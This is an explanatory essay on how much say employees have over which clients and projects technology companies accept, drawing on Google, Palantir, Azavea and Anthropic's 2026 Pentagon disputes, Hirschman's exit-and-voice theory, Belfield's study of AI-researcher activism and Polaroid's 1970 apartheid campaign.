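# Employee voice in which clients and projects a technology company accepts

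## Who decides which clients a technology company serves

Executives at technology companies usually control client selection, the decision to accept, refuse or end work for a customer or on a project. Employees at Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Palantir and some smaller firms have asked for a say, mostly over contracts with armed forces, police and immigration agencies. Some employers explain their choices to staff, some ask for opinions first, and a few have let staff vote on new clients. Almost everywhere, though, one person or a small group makes the final decision, and it is unclear what employee participation changes in those cases.

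A chief executive, a board or a founder normally has the final say over which clients a company serves. Some founders can outvote all other shareholders combined because they own a majority of the company or hold shares with extra votes. A chief executive without that control answers to a board and, through it, to shareholders, and so has less room to turn work down. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Silicon Valley employees increasingly push companies on ethics* (2018), Patrick Ball, an adviser to human rights groups, says that executives of publicly traded companies cannot walk away from an obvious sale without equally obvious pressure against it, such as employees leaving. A founder with control can refuse the sale without such pressure, but can also ignore the employees.

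Azavea built mapping and satellite-imagery software. Another firm with money from the US Defense Department wanted to hire it as a subcontractor to improve GeoTrellis, Azavea's open-source library for processing satellite and aerial images. Some Azavea employees believed the company should never work with the department, but the chief executive disagreed. According to *Project selection*, the chief executive's account of how the firm picked its work, Azavea accepted on the conditions that it would publish everything under an open-source licence, that nobody would need a security clearance, and that every feature would have a clear civilian or humanitarian use. Staff could argue their case, but the chief executive or another executive usually made the final decision.

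### From sales lead to renewal

A contract like that one begins as a sales lead, and several people handle it before most engineers hear of it. Shipley's *Bid Decisions*, a guide from a firm that trains companies to win tenders, recommends at least three decision gates. At the pursuit gate, the company checks that the opportunity fits its strategy and starts planning how to win it. At the bid gate, it commits to a proposal. At bid validation, it looks for anything that would stop the deal before starting the full work of writing the proposal. The manager in charge of the opportunity and senior management decide together at each gate.

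The people who decide weigh mostly commercial factors. A scoring sheet by the consultant Judy Bradt, which appears in the Canadian Commercial Corporation's *How to decide when to bid on U.S. government RFPs* (requests for proposals), gives zero to two points each for the chance of winning, influence with the buyer beforehand, resources, fit with the buyer's criteria, and the value of the deal. Ten points means bid with confidence, seven to nine means caution, and six or fewer means no bid. The sheet has no line for what the customer will do with the product or for staff objections. A contract that half the engineers would refuse to work on can score ten, unless a manager counts their refusal as a shortage of people. The sheet also gives points for contact with the buyer before the agency publishes its request, so a good sales team may have courted a customer for some time before there is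 any document that colleagues elsewhere in the company could come across.

Legal, risk and ethics reviews follow, sometimes after the company has submitted its bid. Early in 2026 Google entered a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for voice-controlled drone swarms and withdrew a few weeks after submitting its proposal. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported, from internal records, that the withdrawal followed an ethics review, while Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, which carries a fuller text of the report, adds that several employees on the project expressed disappointment and that it is unclear how many people elsewhere in Google knew about the bid. So a review can stop a project late, but the reviewers make that decision. Google evaluates hundreds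 of government opportunities a year, according to its spokesperson, and few employees could follow them all even if they had the list.

Executives can approve a contract without telling employees. On 27 April 2026 Google amended an existing Pentagon contract to let the military use its Gemini AI models for classified work. Google signed at four o'clock that afternoon, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). On the same day hundreds of Google's AI researchers sent the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter asking him to refuse. Turner (2026), then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, recalls in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he learned of the deal at 11.45 at night from a Signal group chat; Google never announced it internally. Turner had already written a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a review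 body. The laboratory's head, Demis Hassabis, asked for two senior policy staff to evaluate it, but Google signed the deal before Turner received any assessment. A week later, Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, quoted a DeepMind researcher who said that many staff still did not know about the deal.

Ordinary employees first gain leverage at the staffing stage, when the company needs people willing to do the work. Azavea's chief executive thought that a project would fail if the team due to build it strongly opposed it, and that the company had to find a way to honour such opposition, though this gave nobody a veto.

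It is harder for a company to leave a project once work has started. When Azavea came to regret a contract, its rule was to finish the work, discuss the mistake internally, and then disengage. Larger suppliers may have signed contracts that don't let them do this. Google and Amazon agreed in 2021 to supply cloud services to Israel under Project Nimbus, and Breese (2026) notes in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that the contract bars both companies from shutting the service down or denying it to particular government bodies.

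A company can stop serving a client without breaking a promise by not renewing the contract. Google let its drone-footage contract, Project Maven, lapse after staff protests in 2018. But contracts are also renewed while staff are still debating them. Palantir, a data-analysis company, builds a system called ImmigrationOS for the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, under a contract that was renewed in late September 2025. In December, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that some employees were discussing whether Palantir should end the contract if ICE's use of the system became extrajudicial or broke the company's civil liberties principles.

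Employees mostly hear about contested contracts from each other or from journalists. At Google, concern over Maven spread after an engineer, Liz Fong-Jones, wrote about it on an internal blog, according to AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*. Palantir staff relied on news reports to find out what their employer did for ICE, according to Futurism, citing WIRED's reporting. These cases may not be typical, since both became public disputes and a firm that told its staff about every bid in good time would seldom make the news. But learning late makes it harder for employees to have a say, because hardly any of them know about a potential contract while the company can still drop it at almost no cost, and a running contract is expensive to leave. Many Google employees said in 2018 that they wanted a hearing inside the company and earlier in a product's life, The Christian Science Monitor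 reported.

### Six forms of say

Employees' say in which clients a company accepts can range from an email after the decision to the power to stop a deal. The forms below run from weakest to strongest.

| Form of say | What employees get | What happens when leaders disagree with staff |
|---|---|---|
| Information | News of the contract, before or after signature | Leaders go ahead; staff can only react |
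| Consultation | Leaders ask for their views | Leaders decide otherwise, with or without giving reasons |
| Advisory review | A panel or ethics desk examines the project and makes a recommendation | Leaders may reject the recommendation |
| Opt-out | Permission for an individual to stay off the project | The project goes ahead with other people |
| Binding vote | A staff vote whose result the company has undertaken to follow | Leaders follow the result or break their undertaking |
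| Veto | Power for a named person or group to block the work | The work does not go ahead |

In 2018, Microsoft informed its staff about its military work and allowed some discussion. The company had already bid for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud project, when its leaders addressed the subject at a monthly question-and-answer session with employees. The next day it published *Technology and the US military* (2018), which confirmed that it would keep supplying the armed forces.

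Google employees asked for several forms of voice in 2026. According to a Bloomberg report carried by ThePrint, one petition demanded a live session on the company's military and Homeland Security contracts, disclosure of its ties, and red lines. Red lines are types of work that the company will not do for any client. Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that DeepMind staff in Britain wanted an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

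Advisory panels constrain leaders to different degrees. If a panel's advice is kept private, leaders can overrule it without consequence. Turner wanted any override of the proposed review body to appear in a yearly report to all of Google's AI employees. Leaders would still have made the final decision, but those employees would have learned when they overruled the body.

A binding employee vote can accept or refuse a client, while a veto can only refuse one. With a vote, the outvoted minority may therefore end up working for a client it opposed. A founder who controls the company can generally withdraw either power after granting it, unless a contract, a statute or the company's share structure prevents this.

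### What an opt-out protects

The right to opt out of a project is hard to rank against other forms of employee voice. It is worth more to the person who uses it than any amount of consultation, because their most direct moral concern is not to do the work themselves, but it does not change the company's decision. Microsoft told employees who did not want to work on certain projects that it supported "talent mobility" and that its human resources staff would help them look for other jobs in the company. In the same statement, Microsoft promised the military the best technology it creates. Someone else does the work, and the customer gets the same product. The arrangement may even make a disputed contract easier to carry out, because it moves the employees most likely to complain to other work.

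Letting employees opt out of a project affects whether the company accepts it only if so many opt out, or those who do are so hard to replace, that the company cannot staff it. Opting out then becomes leverage, a way for employees to impose consequences on a company that ignores them.

Opting out also requires a project that the employee can avoid, and many AI researchers don't have one. In 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind workers signed a letter against military contracts. TIME explained that Google's cloud business sells DeepMind's AI to governments and militaries. A researcher who improves Gemini improves it for every customer. One researcher told Nolan that "the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways". Moving to another team would not help much if that team also works on Gemini.

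### Consultancies and platforms

A consultancy sells individual projects, so it can ask who wants each one, what it is for, and whether its employees are willing to build it. It can also write the answers into the contract, as Azavea did with GeoTrellis. A platform company or AI supplier sells one general product to many customers, and the employees who build it may never see what a particular customer does with it.

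How far a company can control the use of its technology depends more on the product than on the company itself. Azavea conceded that it could not control how others used an open-source library. For Cicero, its product for finding and contacting elected officials, it relied on terms of service that let it cut off a customer who used the product to threaten or harass someone. Palantir works closely with its clients but also has difficulty controlling how they use its products. Techdirt's *Palantir Workers Are Finally Noticing The Skulls On Their Caps*, quoting WIRED, describes a staff call in February at which employees asked whether ICE agents could build harmful workflows without the company's help. A member of Palantir's privacy and civil liberties team told staff that month that a sufficiently malicious customer was "basically impossible to prevent at the moment", according to Attack of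 the Fanboy.

In 2026 Google left the Pentagon's drone contest, a separate project with a stated purpose, but about ten weeks later it opened Gemini to the Pentagon for "any lawful government purpose". Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* described both decisions at the time. Such terms, known as "any lawful use", let a government customer do whatever the law permits, without further limits from the supplier. Google's spokesperson defended the deal by distinguishing access to existing models from building custom ones. The agreement includes wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

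Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from DeepMind in October 2026, told the BBC that Google seems to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and only limited knowledge of them. Google replied that it follows a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts, including compliance with its AI principles. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reproduces both statements. Both can be true, because Google can review a contract carefully when signing it without knowing how the Pentagon will use the AI. Turner points out that a reviewer who doesn't know what a use will be cannot weigh its benefits against its harms.

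### Objecting to a client, objecting to a use

Some employees object to a client regardless of the work. Bloomberg's *Google Employees Call on Company to End ICE, CBP Contracts* (2026) reported that more than 900 Google employees demanded in February 2026 that the company sever ties with the US Department of Homeland Security. Others object only to particular uses of their work and would accept other projects for the same client. Azavea's chief executive assumed that no organisation is bad in every respect, so the firm did water projects for the Army Corps of Engineers but refused to work on weapons systems.

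Companies also distinguish between which clients they serve and what work they do for them. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic was holding to red lines on military use in its negotiations with the Pentagon. During those talks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026), the company entered the drone-swarm contest that Google abandoned. Anthropic judged that its submission did not cross those lines, according to the report that UAS Vision reposted. That judgment would not have addressed an objection to having the Pentagon as a client.

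The two objections also need different remedies. Outsiders can often check whether a company serves a customer. Limits on use require enforceable contract terms, a way to see what the customer does, and a right to cut the customer off. The terms of Project Nimbus include no right to cut off even a single agency. Where a supplier has none of these, people who object to one use tend to end up rejecting the whole category of work. The Google staff who wrote to Pichai in April 2026 were worried about inhumane and extremely harmful uses. They concluded that only rejecting all classified work could guarantee against such uses, according to their letter as quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

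### The evidence and its weak points

Outsiders can rarely watch a company choose a client, so most of the evidence is indirect. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit, leaving an organisation one objects to, from voice, trying to change it from within. The distinction helps to explain why a complaint has more influence when the person making it could leave, but it doesn't show how often either exit or voice changes a chief executive's decision.

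Campaign records, such as petitions, open letters and union statements, are plentiful, but organisers produce most of them. The Communication Workers Union announced that 98% of its voting members at DeepMind backed a bid for recognition. Nolan added that there had been no vote among all DeepMind employees, and recognition would cover about 1,000 people. Employees' silence is also hard to interpret, because their contracts may forbid criticism. Sofia Liguori, who resigned from DeepMind in October 2026, told the BBC that her contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life; Breese credits her with helping to force a reversal on gagging former staff. It is hardest to establish whether a protest caused a company to drop a contract, because the company may have had other reasons, and two are on record for the drone contest.

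A company's procedures describe how it is supposed to make decisions. Azavea's account is unusually frank, but it comes from the person who made the decisions. The company did not publish the roughly two dozen case studies behind the account, some of them admitted mistakes, because they contained customer information.

Surveys and interviews can reach employees who never sign anything, but they record what people say they would do, often with no job at stake. Experiments are better for isolating a cause, for instance by changing only the client in a job description and comparing the answers, though the jobs are usually hypothetical or the tasks short. Law is the firmest source on what a company must do and whom it may dismiss, but it differs between countries and reveals little about the many disputes that never reach a court.

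## Arguments for and against an employee say, and where leverage comes from

Employees who want a say in client selection usually argue first that they share the blame for what a client does with the product because they build it. Sofia Liguori, who resigned from DeepMind in October 2026, felt ashamed to work at Google once she realised how hard it was pushing AI into military operations, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's interviews. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that she left over current military contracts, not speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. The academic version of the argument, in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025), is that people make choices at every stage of designing a technology, and the engineers who make them put their own values into the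 result.

However, many engineers work far from the final use of their software. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that engineers feel cut off from the consequences of their work because the industry builds software in separate modules. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton business school, raised a different objection in 2018 in the school's publication, Knowledge at Wharton. He said that one would expect the leaders of a partnership to act on the partners' ethical principles, but that employees of an American corporation have to carry out orders whether they like them or not.

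Neither point removes an engineer's responsibility. Cappelli describes who has authority, and a person who feels remote from a harm can still have contributed to it. But responsibility for one's own work supports letting engineers opt out of a project more directly than it supports giving them a say in the company's decision, because someone who stays off a project has not built it. This responsibility supports a wider say mainly where employees cannot opt out, as is the case for the researchers who improve Gemini.

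### Knowledge and early warning

Engineers also know things about a product that executives don't, such as where it fails and how far its test results carry over to new conditions. Reis therefore proposes treating AI workers as sources of knowledge about the effects of AI as well as people with some power over it. The staff and experts the BBC interviewed worried about how much human oversight there would be at critical moments, which depends partly on the system's reliability.

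However, the people who know how a model fails seldom know how the customer plans to use it, especially in classified work. Executives and lawyers have read the contract, and the customer's officers know the operation. Engineers can answer that the company should therefore combine the two kinds of knowledge before signing. That is a good argument for consultation or an advisory review, but a weaker one for a binding vote, because most voters would know no more about the particular system than the executives do.

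Early warning has a similar limit, because staff can only warn about projects they have heard of. Google's Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, was secret until August 2018. Two anonymous employees who circulated a letter against it wrote that organising against "the latest dubious project cannot be our only safeguard". They asked for a standing procedure, since a company that relies on protest for warnings gets them late and only about projects that leak.

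### Employees as stakeholders

Another argument is that the people who do a company's work have a stake in it and should help to govern it, regardless of how much they know about a given contract. Companies encourage this idea when they recruit with lofty mission statements. Maurice Schweitzer, also at Wharton, said that people who thought they had joined a search company but find themselves working for a defence contractor may feel that their employer has broken a psychological contract. Two bills in the US Congress at that time would have given employees a legal right to help govern companies by electing part of the board. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act set the share at 40% for the largest companies, and the Reward Work Act set it at a third.

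But the people a surveillance system tracks, or a drone may hit, have far more at stake in the contract than employees do, and they have no say in the company's decision. Employees also benefit from a large contract through their pay, shares and job security, so a staff vote could favour work that outsiders fear. Supporters of an employee say can reply that employees are at least able to object, while most of the people affected will never learn who the supplier is. That makes employees a useful check, though they don't represent anyone outside the company.

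### Should engineers settle defence policy?

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, thinks companies should not second-guess elected governments. He told Fortune (2026) that defence companies that restrict whom they work with beyond what the law requires are in effect asking for a "corporatocracy", in which executives control foreign policy. This position also suits his business, which sells weapons to the Pentagon. Leamer (2026) argued in The Washington Times that elected leaders and their appointees are responsible for using force because "They answer to voters. Private contractors do not." Both were commenting on the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

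An article in Tech Policy Press described the same dispute as a disagreement over procurement, in which the military decides what it wants to buy and companies decide what they are willing to sell. On this view, a refusal does not change defence policy, because the government can buy elsewhere or ask Congress to compel supply by law. Reis adds a reason not to leave everything to governments: states often gain more from relying on powerful technology companies than from restraining them.

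The procurement reply works well when there are many suppliers, but less well when only one company can provide what the government needs, because its refusal then limits what an elected government can do. In either case, the objection is to companies refusing lawful work at all. If Amodei may turn down a use on his own authority, it is hard to see why a staff vote for the refusal would make it less democratic.

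### Who speaks for the staff

Open letters show how many people object but don't measure how many of their colleagues have no objection. About 3,000 Google employees signed the April 2018 letter against Project Maven, fewer than 4% of the more than 80,000 people Google's parent company then employed. That November, 20,000 employees and contractors joined a one-day walkout over sexual harassment. More of the staff were evidently willing to act, though a walkout over their own workplace may have had broader appeal.

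Those who didn't sign may have been content, indifferent, unaware or afraid. Liguori told the BBC that people at Google feared reprisals and damage to their careers, and described the mood as roughly "You feel you are being watched". Google replied that it has channels for raising concerns safely and strict policies against retaliation. Unlike a petition, a secret ballot would show how many employees object. But Cappelli doubted that asking would help an employer. If 20% of the staff say no and the company goes ahead anyway, he said, it has probably caused a rebellion or at least a distraction. He preferred that managers judge the staff's mood in advance and tell applicants what kinds of projects the company takes on.

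Some employees support the disputed work on grounds of conscience. An engineer may believe that a democracy's army should have the best tools, or that better targeting spares civilians. Several Google employees were disappointed when the company left the drone-swarm contest. Objectors can answer that taking a contract may make them build something they think is wrong, whereas refusing it only denies supporters the chance to build something they think is right, which they can do at another firm. This answer is much weaker if the company lets objectors opt out. It also doesn't justify counting only the objectors, so anyone who claims a say on grounds of conscience should prefer a ballot, which counts supporters too, to a petition.

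### If another supplier takes the work

A refusal may not stop the work. Dipayan Ghosh of the Harvard Kennedy School told Knowledge at Wharton that companies "know that their competitors are going to do it if they don't". EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) counted eight companies in the Pentagon's agreements of 1 May on AI for classified networks. According to 王, they were Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Oracle, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection. If Google's staff had won, the Pentagon would still have had seven suppliers, some of which might have taken less care.

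The harm done when a careful supplier leaves a project depends on what it would have done differently from its replacement. If it wins enforceable limits on use, or sends engineers who insist on more testing, its departure makes things worse. Experts thought the limits in Google's contract were unenforceable, so, judging by the contract alone, the public would have lost little protection if another supplier had taken over. A replacement may also be slower, more expensive or less capable, so a refusal can affect a project even if the project continues.

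The argument that a client will take refused work elsewhere assumes that someone else is willing to do it, so employees can try to prevent this by organising across companies. Some objectors argue from principle rather than consequences, holding that another person's willingness to do something wrong is no reason to do it oneself. An individual can coherently hold that position, but it doesn't give an executive much reason to think the refusal will help anyone.

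### Exit, voice and loyalty

A chief executive can ignore all of these arguments. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) explains why some complaints get results anyway. Hirschman began with firms whose products were getting worse. Customers could alert managers by leaving (exit) or complaining (voice) while there was still time to fix the problem. He then applied both ideas to members of organisations, including employees. Frey and Schneider (2020), in *Effective Voice*, stress that he never treated exit and voice as mutually exclusive. Some kinds of exit weaken voice and others strengthen it, and Hirschman offered no formula for the best mix.

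An employee's objection carries more weight when the employee might leave. A manager who hears a complaint from someone with another job offer has to consider that ignoring it could mean losing that person. But the threat of leaving works only if the employee is able to leave and seems likely to do it. The manager must also be able to keep the employee by changing course, because an engineer who will leave whatever happens gives the company no reason to drop a contract.

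Actual departures can leave an organisation with fewer critics. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly after lorries began to compete with it. The customers who cared most about service, and would have complained loudest, switched to the lorries. The railway could survive without their money because the state covered its losses. A technology company with a large cash flow is in a similar position if its most principled staff leave one by one. Besides Liguori, Andreas Kirsch and Alex Turner, Google lost a director who objected to its Pentagon contracts and called leaving "unavoidable", according to Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Their exits also served as voice because they drew public attention to the contracts, but they can no longer sign internal letters or refuse assignments.

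In Hirschman's account, loyalty keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment and gives them a reason to speak up. A loyal employee's threat to leave may be more persuasive than a restless employee's because it is out of character. But loyalty can also serve an organisation's leaders. Hirschman observed that members who have power in an organisation, or merely think they do, tend to grow attached to it. A company could therefore use regular consultation to keep its critics without changing any decisions. Hirschman also described how officials in the Johnson administration who doubted the Vietnam War were allowed to dissent, but their colleagues came to expect their objections and discounted them.

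Frey and Schneider distinguish affective voice, which expresses a view and tries to persuade, from effective voice, which has a binding result under a known procedure, as a vote does. They were writing about online communities, but the distinction applies equally well to employers. In a company where the founder keeps final authority, nearly all employee voice is affective, so it needs another source of leverage.

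### Belfield's account of the AI community

AI researchers had unusual leverage in the 2010s. In 2019 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, advised them to "vote with their feet", because they were scarce and each had a lot of power. Belfield (2020) quotes this advice at the start of *Activism by the AI Community*, a study of campaigns between 2013 and 2019, and attributes the researchers' successes to a shortage of people with their skills and a coherent shared culture.

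The shared culture came from attending the same conferences, publishing on the same sites and holding similar ideas about responsible research. It let people organise quickly, even across employers. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of the South Korean university KAIST over a research centre it had opened with the arms company Hanwha Systems. They feared the centre would develop autonomous weapons, and KAIST soon said it would not. Belfield's other cases include the end of Google's work on Maven, its withdrawal from bidding for the Pentagon's JEDI cloud project, and the walkout, which helped end forced arbitration for full-time staff. Campaigns against contracts with US immigration agencies had no such clear result.

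Belfield took a definition of bargaining power from labour economics, in which a side is strong if it can make a failed negotiation harm its opponent a lot and itself only a little. Five factors affect this power.

| Factor | Belfield's assessment in 2020 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Needs constant upkeep, and consumer companies fear bad publicity; helps staff | Little change |
| Bargaining structure | Few unions and many non-disclosure agreements; helps employers | Mostly the same, perhaps slightly better for staff with outside legal or financial support |
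| Way of working | Depends on skilled people who are hard to replace; helps staff | Likely to last, but weaker if work shifts from research to implementation |
| Labour market | Demand for AI skills exceeds supply; helps staff | Supply will grow, but demand may keep pace |
| Commitment to collective action | Fairly strong; helps staff | Uncertain as the community grows and becomes less close-knit |

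Belfield also expected the researchers' influence as experts to shrink but not disappear. They had spoken early, when politicians and executives were still unsure what to think about AI. As the subject became more familiar and more partisan, they would have to argue with people who had already taken positions.

The study gives a plausible explanation for the successes but doesn't test it. All five factors were present in the failed immigration campaigns as well as in the Maven campaign, so scarcity and culture can't fully explain the different outcomes. The size of the contract and the leaders' own wishes may account for some of the difference.

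### Which conditions still hold in 2026

Since Belfield wrote, most technology workers have become easier to replace or more afraid of losing their jobs, though well-known AI researchers still have rare skills and can move between employers. Sum and colleagues interviewed 44 American worker-organisers and describe mass layoffs, outsourcing and falling job security, with companies that adopt AI cutting engineers as well as support staff. Workers on H-1B visas depend on their employer for the right to stay, so they can't easily threaten to leave. The study recruited partly through organising networks, and three of its four researchers had worked on union campaigns. The interviewees had probably faced more retaliation than the average engineer, but layoffs and visa rules also affect workers who have never organised.

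AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, although people still direct much of the work. This bears on Belfield's forecast about the way of working. If a manager can give a departing engineer's tasks to a colleague with AI tools, the departure hurts the company less, so many programmers could lose leverage. The few senior researchers who decide what to build and judge whether it works could gain leverage, because AI may make them more valuable. Turner evidently saw that such people mattered. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he recounts trying to win over Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists, before the company signed its Pentagon deal.

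Google still depends on the public's goodwill more than Palantir does, as Belfield observed. But the need for constant upkeep now gives employees less leverage over military work. A customer with access to an existing model doesn't need a dedicated team of the supplier's engineers, as it would for a custom project, so employees who object have less work to withhold. The bargaining structure has hardly changed, judging by the lifelong ban on criticism that Liguori described.

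As for commitment, Reis wrote in 2025 that resistance among AI workers seemed to have lessened. The letters and resignations of 2026 suggest that it revived, but with less effect. In an appendix, Belfield had treated employees, managers and the government as parties who would all have to agree before AI companies worked widely with the military. But the eight agreements of May 2026 went ahead over the objections of many employees, which shows that those employees did not have a veto.

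### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how these conditions combine. Suppose that a company cares only about money and knows what its staff will do. It gives way when

*N* × *C* + *R* + *H* > *V*

where *N* is the number of employees who would quit over the contract, *C* the average cost of replacing one of them, *R* the loss from damage to the company's reputation, *H* the loss from good applicants who go elsewhere, and *V* the value of the contract, including future work it may bring. *V* should be profit and not the headline price. *C* covers delays and lost knowledge as well as recruitment. All the figures below are invented.

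| Case | Value of contract (*V*) | Would quit (*N*) | Cost of replacing each (*C*) | Reputational and hiring losses (*R* + *H*) | Total cost to company | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small contract, ordinary engineers | $6m | 30 | $150,000 | $2m | $6.5m | Gives way |
| Large contract, same engineers | $400m | 30 | $150,000 | $2m | $6.5m | Keeps contract |
| Large contract, many replaceable staff | $400m | 600 | $150,000 | $30m | $120m | Keeps contract |
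| Large contract, a few who are hard to replace | $400m | 20 | $20m | $30m | $430m | Gives way |

Thirty engineers can stop the small contract but not the large one. Stopping the large one would take nearly 2,500 replaceable employees, far more than 600, assuming the same reputational and hiring costs. Twenty researchers can stop it because losing each one would set back products worth far more than a salary. But if only two of them stay, the total cost to the company falls to $390 million and it keeps the contract.

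The arithmetic also illustrates Hirschman's warning about early departures. Suppose that 12 of the 20 researchers resign in protest before the company decides. Dropping the contract won't bring them back, so their loss no longer affects the choice. Only the remaining eight can still threaten to leave. Their departure and the other losses would cost the company $190 million, which it could avoid by dropping the contract. Unless the resignations add enough bad publicity or persuade others to follow, the company will keep the contract.

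Employees also have more leverage before a company wins a contract than after it signs. When deciding whether to bid, the company should multiply the contract's value by its chance of winning. With a one-in-four chance, the $400 million contract is worth $100 million at the bidding stage. Losing the 600 replaceable employees would cost $120 million, so they could persuade the company not to bid. They would fail after it signed, because the contract would then be worth the full $400 million. Google's withdrawal from JEDI, which was worth perhaps $10 billion, is therefore weaker evidence of leverage than the price suggests, because Google gave up only a chance of winning the contract.

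Employees who object to a project can hurt the company without quitting. Cappelli pointed out that technology staff can avoid a team they object to, or not work very hard on its project. Managers can reduce the harm from objections by hiring people who already know about the work and don't mind it. Over several years, that lowers *N* without any argument over a particular client.

### What the calculation omits

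A government customer can punish a refusal. After Amodei held to his limits, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That label had historically been for foreign adversaries, and it meant that other companies with Pentagon business might have to cut ties with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026). A company that refuses can therefore lose customers who had nothing to do with the disputed contract. If the company in the illustration expected to lose another $100 million this way, refusal would cost it $500 million and the 20 researchers would no longer prevail.

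The formula counts what the company could lose but not what employees could. Janice Bellace, a Wharton professor of legal studies, explained that employers in every American state except Montana can dismiss people for any reason or none, as long as they don't break a specific law such as the ban on discrimination. An engineer with a mortgage and a visa may not even sign a letter, though one with savings and three job offers may accept the risk. Fear reduces both the number of employees who would quit and the number executives believe would quit. If executives doubt the threat, a group with enough leverage in theory can still lose.

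Leaders also have convictions that don't depend on how many employees are likely to resign. Amodei refused terms that the Pentagon wanted, and Luckey says he will sell to whomever the US government allows. A chief executive who already dislikes a contract may need only a modest protest to drop it, while one who thinks the work is a patriotic duty may accept losses well above the contract's value. Founder control makes either choice easier, because no board can overrule it.

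## Employee campaigns from Polaroid to Project Maven, 1970 to 2018

One of the earliest campaigns by technology workers over their employer's customers began in 1970 at Polaroid, the maker of instant cameras. At the headquarters in Cambridge, Massachusetts, Caroline Hunter, a chemist, and Ken Williams, a photographer, saw a sample identity card on a notice board with a colleague's photograph and the name of a South African government department. They spent two weeks in the library reading about South Africa, where the apartheid government made black South Africans carry passbooks, identity documents that controlled where they could live and work. Polaroid sold a system called the ID-2 that produced photographs for identity cards in about a minute.

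Williams first tried to settle the matter privately by telling an executive on 1 October what he had found. Managers replied that they did not know whether Polaroid was in South Africa, and then that any presence there was small. Ramirez writes in *How Two African-American Employees Exposed Polaroid's Role In Apartheid South Africa* that they asked him to find out more and come back, but he wanted action and skipped the next meeting. He, Hunter and a few colleagues formed the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement and put up flyers.

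Unger's *Workers Protest Polaroid's Policy* (1970) reported that more than 200 people, most of them workers, rallied near the headquarters a week later. The movement wanted Polaroid to leave South Africa completely, condemn apartheid publicly, and give its South African profits to liberation movements. The company said in a memorandum that it had not sold identification equipment to the government for the apartheid programme, but according to Jones, a scholar of Black photography, it had supplied the country's army and air force. Two weeks after the rally, Polaroid stopped selling any product, including film, that might be used for passbooks, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Polaroid Stops Selling Its Film Products To South Africa* (1970).

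But Polaroid would not leave South Africa. *Polaroid in Südafrika*, a history of the dispute, quotes the company's founder, Edwin Land, as saying that if it cut off all its business there, it would soon have "a series of new demands" from a movement of two or three people (Jelonnek, 2019). On 27 October the movement called for a worldwide boycott of Polaroid.

### An employee committee under a founder

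Land was Polaroid's chairman, president and director of research, and he had the final say in practice, whatever his share of the votes. In November the company announced that a committee of employees would study what it should do in South Africa. The committee had 14 members, black and white, from all over the company. It sent two black and two white members to South Africa, and on their return they unanimously recommended staying for the time being. Polaroid published the result in January 1971 in full-page newspaper advertisements headed "An Experiment in South Africa", which Facing History's *What Is Ethical?* reprints in part.

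Under the experiment, Polaroid kept selling to private customers through its South African distributor, Frank & Hirsch. The distributor was to stop selling to the government, raise the pay of its black employees and train them for better jobs. Polaroid would spend part of its South African profits on education for black people.

After a year, Polaroid reported that the average monthly pay of the distributor's black employees had risen by 22% to $127, and that eight of them had become supervisors. It had also given three education grants totaling $75,000. The Southern Africa Committee (1972), an activist group that opposed the experiment, quoted these figures and compared the wages with local estimates of the cost of living. The lowest-paid employees now earned $98 a month, which Johannesburg's city council considered the minimum for a family of five in Soweto, excluding medical care and schooling.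 Another local body put the poverty line at $155. Polaroid conceded that the visible effects on other companies had been limited.

These were real gains for the distributor's 151 black employees, but they are weak evidence of the committee's power. Polaroid had restricted sales for passbooks before the committee reported, and Land already opposed leaving South Africa. The committee made no recommendation that Land disliked, so its power was not tested. The company also chose the four travellers, who were a vice-president, Thomas Wyman, and three "company-selected employees", according to Frazier in *Black Students Attack Polaroid On South Africa*. The committee may have reached its view honestly, but the public account of its reasoning was Polaroid's own advertisement.

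### What happened to the organisers

Williams left Polaroid in October 1970, but accounts of his departure differ. Jones writes that the company let him go after warning him to be quiet, while Polaroid said he had resigned. Dissent's *When Polaroid Workers Fought Apartheid* says he resigned in protest. An ally of the movement wrote in the Southern Africa Committee (1971) newsletter that one of three departing employees had been "persuaded" to resign.

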